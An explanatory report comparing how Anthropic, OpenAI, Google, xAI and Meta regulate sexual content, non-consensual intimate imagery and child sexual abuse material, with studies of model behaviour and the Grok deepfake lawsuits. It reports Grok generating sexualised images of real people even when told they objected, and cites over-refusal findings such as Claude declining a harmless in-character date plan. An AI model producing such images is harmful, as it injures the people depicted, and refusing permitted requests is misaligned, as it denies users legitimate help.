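Anthropic has the strictest rule. Its users may not "depict or request" sexual intercourse or sex acts, so asking breaks the rule even if Claude declines. They also may not generate content related to sexual fetishes or fantasies, depict incest or bestiality, or engage in erotic chats. The ban is one of the company's universal standards, which apply to every use of Claude.

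Google bans sexually explicit content and gives as an example material created "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". Because this is only an example, it's unclear whether the ban also covers graphic scenes with some other purpose. This matters less for novelists because Google makes an exception for artistic work.

OpenAI's usage rules ban "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" and exposing minors to sexual material, but have no clause against consensual content for adults. OpenAI restricts that content in its model behaviour policy, the Model Spec. The version dated 27 October 2025 told the model not to generate erotica, or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts (OpenAI, 2025). Neither users nor developers could switch the rule off.

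The Spec illustrates the rule with two requests. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write one full of sexual tension but without graphic detail. When a user asks in crude terms what happens during intercourse, the model should explain the biology rather than refuse, which OpenAI counts as a violation.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". None of the 16 headings in his commentary concerns sexual content, so the restriction on erotica has probably survived in some form.

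xAI's SpaceXSI policy forbids undressing real people in pictures and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". Both items come under privacy and the right of publicity, which invented characters don't have. xAI has also built sexual material into its product. In July 2025 it gave Grok an animated companion called Ani, which flirts with users and can appear in lingerie, and in August it added a "spicy" setting to its image and video generator.

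Meta's policy for Llama 3 prohibits sexual violence, sexual solicitation and illegally supplying obscene material to minors. It also prohibits omitting legally required age checks, a rule that assumes some customers will lawfully run adult services. Mistral's bans on prostitution, sexual violence and non-consensual intimate imagery don't obviously cover fiction about consenting adults.

Companion services also differ on erotic role-play. Character.AI has long banned pornographic content. Replika, an app that gives each user a single AI companion, allowed erotic role-play until it abruptly removed the feature in February 2023. After users protested, it restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change.

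### Four users

Suppose a literary novelist wants help with a scene in which a married couple have sex for the last time before they separate. Anthropic's clause prohibits the scene if it describes the sex, whatever its literary purpose. Anthropic's rule on graphic violence only forbids promoting, trivialising or glorifying it, so Claude may describe the husband's murder for the same novelist. Google's artistic exception fits the sex scene well, and xAI has no rule against it.

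OpenAI's rules allow the scene in principle, since the novel is an artistic context, but the train example suggests that ChatGPT will leave out the graphic detail unless the literary purpose is clear. If the novelist writes the scene, ChatGPT could fix the grammar even if it would have declined to write the scene itself. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told the model to translate, paraphrase or correct sensitive text that a user supplies, as long as it adds no new disallowed material. The company reasoned that someone who already has the text gains little harmful capability from a corrected copy.

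The next user has pain during sex and wants to know what might help. None of these policies is aimed at such questions, and refusing to answer could do harm. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) cites research on SnehAI, a sexual-health chatbot for young people in India, where nearly half of users' messages were deeply personal questions about sexual and reproductive health. Anthropic's wording suits such questions least well. It bans content "related to" fetishes, which, read literally, would stop a worried user from asking whether a fetish is normal, although the clause's heading refers only to explicit content. An operator that used Claude to recommend treatments would also have to follow Anthropic's separate rules for medical advice, which require a qualified person to review each recommendation before a patient relies on it.

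Suppose instead that an adult who has proved her age wants an erotic role-play with an invented character. Anthropic's policy bans erotic chats for everyone, including verified adults. Google's policy also prohibits the role-play, because its purpose is sexual gratification. xAI's policy allows it. Asking ChatGPT for it breaks no rule, but the model should decline the explicit parts. If she then tries to trick the model into continuing, she breaks OpenAI's rule against circumventing its safeguards.

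An operator planning an app that writes adult fiction has fewer choices than these individuals. Anthropic says its policy doesn't "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so a publisher of erotica could use Claude for its accounts or contracts, but not for the stories. Google lists pornography as an example of prohibited content, which describes the app fairly closely. OpenAI's usage policy would allow the app if it kept minors out. But in October 2025 OpenAI was still "exploring" how to let developers generate erotica, so the model might not write what the app needed.

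xAI's policy contains nothing against the app, as long as no character resembles a real person. The operator could also run a downloadable model that has no list of prohibited uses, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer. The operator would then be responsible for keeping the stories lawful and the readers adult, with no provider's filter as a second check.

### How models answer graded requests

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, tested four models in April and May 2025. The main test had 20 prompts, five each at four levels: romantic, mildly suggestive, explicit and graphic. Most asked the model to play the user's girlfriend. Lai scored each answer from 0, a complete refusal, to 4, a direct or strongly implied description of sexual activity. A score of 1 meant a polite refusal with an alternative, 2 meant platonic or romantic role-play, and 3 meant romance with sexual undertones.

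| Model | Pattern across the 20 prompts | A mildly suggestive prompt | An explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused all 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Played romantic scenes, then steered away politely | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Joined in at first, refused all five graphic prompts | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Inconsistent | 4 | 1 |

Claude was stricter than its maker's published rules, while Gemini was more permissive than Google's. Claude refused even to plan a romantic date in character, a request that is hard to classify as erotic chat. Gemini answered a mildly suggestive prompt with the most sexual kind of response on the scale, although Google's policy already banned content made for sexual gratification.

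Lai claims that DeepSeek practised "performative refusal", promising to keep things respectful and then describing kisses and undressing in the same answer. The quoted answers support this, but Lai's account of DeepSeek is inconsistent. Lai cites the answer to one prompt as explicit engagement but elsewhere scores it 1, which means a polite refusal. Lai also describes the answer to another prompt as a categorical refusal, then quotes it as sexual content in the next passage. DeepSeek may have been erratic, but some of the apparent variation could come from the scoring or the write-up.

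Lai also attributes an ethical theory to each model, saying that Claude's uniform refusals reflect "deontological harm prevention", meaning duties that hold whatever the consequences, while GPT-4o weighs costs and benefits. Twenty role-play prompts can't establish this, because a cautious filter would produce the same refusals without applying any ethical theory.

*Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found Google's model more permissive than OpenAI's. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental accepted 54 percent of sexual prompts on average, and GPT-4o accepted 37 percent. Both models accepted one mild prompt in 90 percent of trials. Gemini accepted one of the explicit prompts in about 7 percent of trials, and GPT-4o never accepted it. The models therefore differed mostly on prompts between these extremes.

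*OR-Bench* (2024), an older benchmark, measures over-refusal with prompts that look harmful but are safe, and includes toxic prompts to check that models don't accept everything. Claude 3 Opus refused many of the safe prompts in other categories but fewer of those about sexual topics. This contrasts with Lai's result, most likely because the requests were of a different kind, since a model can discuss sex freely and still refuse to role-play as a user's girlfriend. Mistral's models were among the more permissive and accepted more than half of the toxic sexual prompts.

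Providers have since replaced the models tested in all three studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what chatbots write today. The mismatch between policy and behaviour is probably more durable, since it also appeared in the tests of political speech.

### ChatGPT's planned adult mode

OpenAI's move towards erotica began with its Model Spec. After the first version appeared in May 2024, many users and developers asked for what OpenAI calls a "grown-up mode". In February 2025 the company relaxed the Spec's rules on sexual and violent material. Fortune (2025) describes the change as a shift away from "AI paternalism" that permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts.

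Some coverage made the change sound larger than it was. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes the February text's statement that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". In the Spec, however, "prohibited" refers to the strictest category. Erotica about adults moved into a milder category, "sensitive" content, which the model could produce only in suitable contexts. People who asked ChatGPT for pornography still got a refusal or a toned-down version.

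In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental-health risks, but that new tools now allowed it to relax the rules in most cases. Users whose age OpenAI couldn't confirm would get the settings for teenagers.

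The announcement drew criticism, and Altman defended it as part of an effort to "allow more user freedom". The company postponed the December launch, and Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that Fidji Simo, its head of applications, then gave early 2026 as the launch date.

OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reports that investors and internal teams had safety concerns. Investors were alarmed after Grok generated child sexual abuse material and, even after a safety patch, still let users make sexualised images of people without their consent. OpenAI also worried about minors, because its system for estimating users' ages was wrong more than 10 percent of the time. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that the company had chosen to concentrate on productivity software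 and didn't want the regulatory pressure. That is an outsider's interpretation, and OpenAI didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

Reports differ on how final the decision is. Axios wrote that OpenAI had "nixed" the plan. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, a column in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, still described the company as studying the idea, but with no launch date after repeated delays. In both accounts, adults who ask ChatGPT for erotica face the existing restrictions.

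### Should a chatbot write erotica for adults?

The argument for allowing sexual content starts from adult autonomy. In many countries adults may lawfully read, write and sell erotica, and a company whose general-purpose writing tool refuses to help substitutes its taste for theirs. Lai cites Savic, who argues that excessive prohibition can treat ordinary sexuality as an illness and marginalise people who benefit from AI companions. Lai adds that romance writers and sex educators face unpredictable barriers to legitimate work.

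A provider can answer that erotica is easy to find elsewhere and that a company may decide what to sell, just as a bookshop doesn't censor anyone by declining to stock pornography. This is a good answer to a casual user who wants a steamy story, since other services will write one. It is less convincing for a romance novelist, who wants the same editing help that a crime novelist gets and has to find a different tool for one chapter.

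Opponents worry about emotional dependence. Lai cites Shevlin on this risk, as well as on the privacy of intimate conversations and chatbots' inability to offer real empathy. About one in five American adults has chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partner, according to figures from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute reported by Axios.

But dependence probably has more to do with companionship than with explicit description. Someone can become attached to a chatbot that remembers their birthday and never mentions sex, and a ban on describing sex acts would not prevent that. Someone who reads a single erotic story has no partner to depend on. Dependence is therefore a stronger objection to erotic role-play with a persistent character than to erotica in general, and OpenAI had promised more human-like personalities alongside its adult mode. Replika's experience shows that once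 people are attached, a provider can also hurt them by withdrawing the feature.

The most practical objection to allowing sexual content is that minors could access it. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, even a small error rate in estimating ages would expose many children to explicit conversations. OpenAI's plan to treat anyone of unconfirmed age as a teenager would have reduced that risk, but it would have meant asking more adults for proof of age. Some would refuse to link an identity document to their sexual fantasies, with good reason, because a leak could be damaging. The objection justifies strict age checks for a mass-market chatbot, but it applies less to a small service that admits only people who have shown an identity document.

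Prohibiting explicit content protects a provider's reputation, but there is also a safety argument for it. The Grok scandal involved sexual content depicting children and real people, which no one planning an adult mode proposed to allow. Still, once a model will write or draw explicit scenes, its safeguards have to distinguish a fictional adult from a real one and a 19-year-old from a 17-year-old, often from a few words in a prompt. A model that refuses all explicit requests doesn't have to make those distinctions, so its mistakes are more likely to be needless refusals than illegal images. The argument is stronger for pictures than for text, because a generated photograph of a real person can do harm that a story about an invented couple can't.

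Demand for sexual content will remain even if the large companies refuse to provide it. Axios reports that the most popular pornography site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, compared with 1.2 billion for Netflix. Follows expects smaller and more entrepreneurial companies to serve the market, much as the adult industry adopted online payments and subscriptions early. Some may check ages more carefully than ChatGPT would have, since adult content would be their whole business, but others will have fewer safety staff and less of a reputation to lose.

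## Sexual images of real people made without consent

Some non-consensual intimate imagery is real, such as a nude photo that a man posts of his ex-girlfriend without her consent. AI can also generate such imagery from an ordinary picture. The best-known method, nudification, alters a picture of a clothed person to make them appear naked.

### Why consent is the test

Whether an intimate image of a real person breaks a provider's rules depends on whether that person consented, so even a fairly mild picture of a woman can be a violation if she didn't agree to it. Providers usually judge erotica by how explicit it is. A graphic story about an invented couple involves no one whose consent is needed.

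A recent lawsuit is partly about pictures without nudity. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the founder of MuslimGirl.com sued on 18 November over pictures that Grok allegedly made from a photo of her in a fur coat and hijab. Some showed her in a bikini or lingerie, and one removed the hijab along with her clothes. She argues in her complaint, which remains unproven, that removing the hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". A filter that only detects bare skin would miss a picture that removed only the hijab.

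Consent is also limited to a particular use. A woman who posts a beach photo has agreed to let people see that photo, but not to let a stranger make her swimsuit transparent. Someone who poses nude for a partner has not agreed to have the pictures published.

To fall under these rules, a picture must be intimate or sexual as well as non-consensual, since newspapers print unflattering pictures of people every day without asking them. Explicitness therefore still matters, though less. Meta's rule for its social networks, as the Oversight Board applied it to one video, had three criteria: an apparently private and non-commercial setting, a person who was at least "near nude", and a lack of consent.

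Meta judges consent by signals such as a report from the person depicted, a vengeful caption or confirmation from an independent source. In the Board's case, Meta said it had no indication that the woman was real, because she hadn't reported the video. Such signals can help a social network decide whether to remove a post, but they are much less useful to a chatbot, which has to decide before the picture exists and usually before the person depicted knows anyone has asked for it.

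### How the clauses differ

| Provider | What the clause prohibits | Depends on consent? | Covers text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-consensual intimate imagery, "including AI-generated material or tools designed to produce it" | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | "Non-consensual intimate content" | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Content that "facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery" | Yes | No |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | "Undressing or nudifying real persons", or otherwise altering their image or likeness to put them in an intimate or sexual context | No | Probably not |

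Anthropic's clause is the most detailed. It bans tools for making these images, which matters because Claude can write software. A user who asks Claude to help build a nudifying website breaks the rule even if no one has uploaded a photo yet. The clause also covers threats to share an image, which blackmailers often make without ever publishing the image.

Google lists non-consensual intimate imagery among dangerous and illegal activities, alongside child sexual abuse and terrorism, and puts pornography under a separate heading. The clause doesn't require the image to be illegal where the user lives, so it probably applies even in countries with no law on generated images. Google also has a form for people whose likeness another user has generated or altered in the Gemini app without their explicit consent, whether or not the image is sexual. It doesn't accept removal requests through that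 form and directs people to a different one to request the removal of illegal content.

OpenAI's clause is the shortest and also the broadest as worded, because it refers to "content" instead of "imagery". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not define "intimate" in their policies.

xAI's clause does not mention consent at all. Taken literally, it prohibits a woman from undressing her own photo. xAI does use consent in *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), its page for people who want a picture removed. That page covers both real and synthetic images that show an identifiable person in an intimate or sexual context without their consent.

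According to Digital Watch's *Meta under fire over AI deepfake celebrity chatbots*, Reuters found that Meta's AI tools had produced photorealistic sexualised images of famous women, including in chatbots that posed as them. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that the tools should not have generated intimate pictures of adult celebrities and blamed a failure to enforce the company's policies.

### The Grok images

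xAI put Grok's image editor inside the social network X in late 2025. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a public request to change her clothes or pose, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Requests surged after Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a picture of himself in a bikini. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, reports estimates that Grok may have harmed millions of people in the following days.

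The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and used an AI tool to classify them. It counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. From the sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, or roughly 190 a minute. The New York Times used a more conservative method over nine days and estimated 1.8 million out of 4.4 million.

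Both figures are counts of images, not victims, and one woman may appear in dozens of them. The Center didn't examine the requests, so its total may include invented people, willing subjects and photos in which the person already wore a swimsuit. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports two attorneys general as saying that Grok victimised millions of people, but the number of people is much less certain than the number of images. Even if only one in ten images in the lower estimate was non-consensual, Grok would have published 180,000 such images in nine days.

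Some of the pictures showed children, in breach of xAI's separate rule on child safety.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This meant that fewer people could make requests and that each request was linked to a payment method, but it didn't change which edits the tool would perform. Virginia's later complaint alleges that people could still produce abusive images after the change.

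A broader restriction followed on 14 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction also applied to subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X promised to remove posts containing non-consensual nudity.

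In the same announcement, X said it would prevent all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "for those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. This limit on generating images depended on local law, while the measure covering edits made through Grok's public account applied worldwide.

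A regional block fits each country's law but protects victims poorly. If X applies the block based on the user's location, a man in a country without such a law can still make a picture of a woman in a country that has one, and her friends in that country can see it. X's filter also follows local law even where the company's own policy is stricter. Musk took a similar approach to nudity on the day of the announcement, writing that Grok's adult setting should allow topless images of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", with variations by region.

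Reuters tested the new restrictions in the second half of January. Nine reporters uploaded photos of themselves and their colleagues, fully clothed, and asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised versions, often warning it that the subject had not consented. The chatbot complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was producing fewer such pictures than before.

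The test was small, and the reporters designed their requests to provoke a failure, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. A provider can usually say that it had no way of knowing whether the person in a photo consented, but that excuse is weaker here because the user had told the chatbot that she didn't.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform.

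### What xAI added to its policy

xAI's policy of January 2025 was less than a page long. The text of August 2026 is roughly twice as long, and these are the changes that matter most for intimate images:

| January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Users are free to use the service "as you see fit", within limits | Users are free to use the service, within limits |
| Bans "illegal activities" | Bans "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities" |
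| Bans violating a person's privacy or right to publicity | Keeps the ban and adds examples, starting with "undressing or nudifying real persons" |
| Bans depicting likenesses "in a pornographic manner" | Keeps the wording but makes it one of those examples |
| No clause on paid services | Bans running websites that sell prohibited outputs |
| Bans circumventing safeguards without permission | Keeps the ban and also names jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules |

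The line on undressing fills a large gap. Most people don't consider a picture of someone in a bikini pornographic, so the most specific clause in SpaceXSI's earlier text did not clearly cover the kind of picture that made Grok notorious. A victim could still have cited the ban on violating privacy, but it was unclear whether that ban covered edited photos.

xAI's new ban on nudifying real people predates August. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) recorded it on 12 July, so xAI added it in the 18 months before that, and not necessarily in response to the scandal. The ban on selling prohibited outputs is aimed at businesses that sell nudified pictures made with Grok.

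SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) state that they don't govern Grok on X, where X's own terms apply. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021) banned posting or sharing intimate photos and videos that someone had "produced or distributed" without consent. That wording suited a website where people uploaded pictures, but by 2026 X's own software was making them. The August 2026 version of X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) also bans creating or manipulating content that "sexualizes or exposes an identifiable real adult" without explicit consent.

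### A bikini, an advert, a painting and a story

If a man takes a colleague's portrait from the company website and asks a chatbot to show her in a bikini, xAI's policy now prohibits this fairly clearly, because it has a clause that covers removing a person's clothes and putting them in a sexual context. The other three companies have no clause that describes this kind of edit, so the answer depends partly on whether a bikini counts as "intimate". Each has another rule it could use, however. OpenAI can apply its separate rule on likeness, since the image would look real and she hasn't agreed to it. Anthropic could rely on its ban on humiliating individuals, and Google on its rules about privacy and harassment.

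A swimwear company might want to use AI to take a photo of a model in last year's bikini and show her in this year's. If the picture isn't explicit and she has signed a release that allows AI editing, it complies with OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's rules. It should also comply with xAI's, because swapping one bikini for another doesn't undress her. But if the original photo showed her in a tracksuit, making the same advert would mean undressing a real person, and xAI's clause has no exception for consent. The block on Grok's public account, as X announced it, had no such exception either.

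A rule that ignores consent also blocks advertisers whose models have agreed to an edit, but this is probably a small drawback. The company can hire a photographer instead, whereas a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake picture of her can't make them forget it. A model who agreed to a new pattern also hasn't agreed to a see-through fabric, and a chatbot couldn't check what the release allows. xAI's terms require users to promise that they have obtained every necessary consent for a likeness they upload. This puts the risk of a false promise on the user but doesn't help detect one.

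Nobody would mistake a Renaissance-style painting of a reclining nude with a neighbour's recognisable face for a photograph, so OpenAI's likeness rule, which requires possible confusion about authenticity, doesn't apply. OpenAI's ban on non-consensual intimate content does apply, because it has no such requirement. Anthropic's and Google's clauses cover imagery in general, which includes paintings, and xAI's clause mentions a person's "likeness" as well as their image. Google could in theory allow the painting under its artistic exception, but it is hard to see why it would when the neighbour is a private person who knows nothing about the picture.

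A nude caricature of a president is harder to judge. Cartoonists have long used nudity to ridicule the powerful, and a crude drawing of a naked emperor is plainly a comment on him. Anthropic exempts disclosed satire from its rule on impersonation, but not from its rule on intimate imagery. OpenAI and xAI have no exception for satire in their clauses. A provider that blocks the caricature restricts some political expression in return for a simpler rule, though the artist can still draw it by hand.

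OpenAI's ban on intimate "content" covers an erotic story about a named actress, even if the story has no images. Anthropic's and Google's clauses on imagery don't cover it, but both companies ban sexually explicit material anyway, though Google can make an exception for art. xAI may allow the story. Its ban on pornographic depictions concerns "likenesses", which a story without pictures probably doesn't contain, and a story labelled as fiction would probably not put the actress in a false light. Grok users may therefore be allowed to generate a pornographic story about an actress but not an image that puts her in a bikini.

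This result makes some sense, because readers know that the story is invented, while a realistic picture can be mistaken for evidence. The difference in harm is smaller if the user sends the story to the actress herself, or if its subject is a classmate rather than a celebrity.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Authorities in Europe acted within days. On 2 January French ministers reported the images to prosecutors, and Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) quotes the government as calling them "clearly illegal". A month later, investigators searched X's Paris offices, according to *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Private claimants and American states followed, and by the end of 2026 the main cases stood as follows:

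| Case | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| European Commission against X | No decision by 3 December 2026 |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, against X | Narrowed to illegal content on 14 October 2026 |
| Paris prosecutors and X | Search of X's offices on 3 February 2026 |
| Ashley St. Clair against xAI, New York | Filed on 15 January 2026 |
| Baltimore against X, xAI and SpaceX | Filed on 24 March 2026 |
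| Women's proposed class action, California | Judge refused to pause or move it in September 2026 |
| Al-Khatahtbeh against xAI and X, California | Filed on 18 November 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon against SpaceX, X and xAI | Filed on 23 November 2026 |

The division between X and Grok has limited the investigation by Ofcom, the British regulator. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and three days later called X's new restrictions a "welcome development", but kept investigating. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so its case concerns X, the social network where the pictures appeared. Ofcom staff then used their own accounts and devices to audit how X and Grok behaved.

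In October, Ofcom dropped the part of its case about protecting children from pornography, after X fixed an unrelated fault in its age checks (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The part about intimate images and other illegal content continues. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued the provisional notice required before a final decision.

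EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates, and the European Commission can examine X's reports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. She argues that X should have included it because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Grok posts pictures in X's own threads, which weakens the defense X could presumably offer, that a separate company developed the chatbot. Vergnolle also doubts that the EU's new ban on nudification tools will help much if regulators don't enforce existing rules.

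The American suits focus on what the companies promised, which avoids some of the difficulty of deciding who created each picture. Baltimore is suing under its consumer protection law and claims that xAI promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). Virginia and Oregon make similar claims. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

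The possible penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The total would depend on how the court counts violations, and Oregon wants each misleading statement or omission to count separately. A court order to change the product could matter more than the money, particularly since Virginia says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued.

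Individual victims face other obstacles. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that in July a federal judge allowed the women in the proposed class action to remain anonymous because they reasonably feared retaliation. xAI then failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that after she reported the pictures of her, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

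### Are users alone responsible?

X warned in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms also make users responsible for their inputs and the chatbot's outputs, and require them to cover the company's losses from resulting claims. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, X's safety team replied that people had deliberately got around its safeguards.

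It is partly right to hold the user responsible. The user picks the victim, supplies the photo and usually knows that she hasn't agreed. Someone who does this with ordinary photo-editing software is responsible for the result, and few people would blame the software company. Holding users responsible may also deter those who would switch to another tool to get around a filter.

But the comparison with photo-editing software fails because of what the company did. Grok carried out a one-line request in seconds, with no skill needed from the user, and then posted the picture from its own account under the victim's photo. Ordinary editing software doesn't add a button for undressing the woman in somebody else's post, and it doesn't publish the result. The claim that users alone are responsible is weakest here, because the user requested the picture but the company's system made and published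 it.

The company also had warning. In August 2025, four months before the flood of images, a coalition of non-profit groups asked American authorities to investigate the "spicy" setting in xAI's image generator, citing non-consensual intimate imagery among their concerns (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wrote again in January, rejecting the idea that the AI had "gone rogue" and attributing the pictures to "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company.

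Virginia's complaint goes further, alleging that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". No court has yet tested this allegation, and a company can neglect safety without intending the consequences. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which could reflect either intent or neglect.

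X's defence that users circumvented its safeguards may be true of some pictures, but it doesn't easily explain the typical request of early January, which users made openly and in plain language. In the Reuters test, reporters told Grok that the subject objected, and it often complied anyway. Other companies' chatbots refused those requests, and the volume on Grok's public account fell once X restricted it, so X could evidently have prevented many of the pictures.

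Both the user and the company can be responsible for these images. A man who has a picture made to humiliate a colleague is fully to blame for doing so, but the company is also to blame if it built a tool that makes such pictures on request. The company's responsibility is greatest when it publishes the image, as happened with Grok on X. It is smaller when a user gets around a serious safeguard in a private chat, and smaller still when someone alters a downloaded model on their own computer.

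The terms of service cannot settle the matter, because they are an agreement between the company and the user, and the woman in the picture may never have accepted them. The terms can also work against a victim who does use the service. Belanger reported that victims who asked Grok to delete a picture might have to sue in a court of Musk's choosing. Under xAI's current terms, most disputes go to two counties in Texas.

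## Sexual content involving minors

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that sexually depicts or exploits a person under 18. American statutes still use the older term "child pornography", which child-protection groups avoid because it makes evidence of a crime sound like a type of pornography. Many providers also prohibit sexualising minors, which covers presenting a child as a sexual object, whether or not the result meets a legal definition of CSAM.

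Providers prohibit this category more absolutely than any other. Consent can make an intimate picture of an adult acceptable, but a child can't give it, and proving that the user is an adult makes no difference. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. A company therefore can't keep the material while it considers whether the user had a good reason. Rodriguez and colleagues add that each viewing of such images harms the children in them again.

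### What the clauses name

| Provider | Age line | Fiction or role-play | AI-generated material | Grooming | Impersonating a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction" | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Under 18 | Role-play only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | None | No | No | No | No |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | None | No | No | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 3 and 4 | None | No | No | No | No |

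Anthropic bans fetishising or sexualising minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model". It applies the same age limit everywhere because countries set different ages of consent and adulthood, so users can't argue that a 17-year-old counts as an adult where they live. Anthropic also treats content designed to impersonate a minor as a form of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them.

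OpenAI rewrote its clause in October 2026, with effect from 20 November. The previous version, which ConductAtlas recorded, was a single list that put CSAM alongside dangerous challenges and unhealthy dieting. The new version separates child sexual abuse from the rules on teenagers' use of OpenAI's products. The part on abuse also names sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) and ends with a ban on any "other usage or behaviour that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of children".

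"Underaged sexual or violent roleplay" is harder to interpret after the rewrite. It used to be in the general list, where it could refer to the age of either the user or the character. It is now under the heading on teenagers, so it seems to be mainly about young users. An adult who asks for sexual role-play with a fictional child would still break the ban on "sexualizing children". The clause doesn't mention fiction, but OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) confirms that stories placing minors in sexual or abusive situations violate the company's policies.

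Google prohibits content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation". Read literally, this is the broadest of the five clauses, since it would cover even a newspaper report about an abuse trial. Google gives a more careful definition in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation*, which lists sextortion, trafficking and sexualisation, but that page explains its rules for publishers, not chatbot users.

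SpaceXSI has the shortest clause, "Sexualizing or exploiting children". xAI's earlier policy listed nearly the same words as an example of "illegal activities", so a user could have argued that lawful material was exempt. The current heading also covers harmful and abusive activities, which weakens that argument. The earlier policy was already in force when Grok posted sexualised pictures of children in the winter of 2025–26.

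Meta's licence terms for Llama 3 forbid soliciting, creating, acquiring or disseminating "child exploitative content". They also forbid "failure to report Child Sexual Abuse Material", and the Llama 4 policy repeats the clause. None of the other four providers treats a user's failure to report such material as a breach in itself. Meta has a reason to include the clause, since it can't monitor downloaded models.

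A short clause can prohibit as much as a long one. "Sexualizing children" arguably covers stories and drawings without mentioning them. The longer clauses mainly help prevent disputes, since a user who has read Anthropic's policy can't claim to have thought fiction was exempt.

### How Anthropic's clause grew

In September 2023, Anthropic covered the subject in one paragraph, which prohibited content related to grooming, paedophilia and nudity, or content that "describes, encourages, supports or distributes" any form of child sexual exploitation. The paragraph didn't specify an age cutoff or mention AI-generated material or fiction. The word "describes" was too broad, because it also applied to court reports about exploitation.

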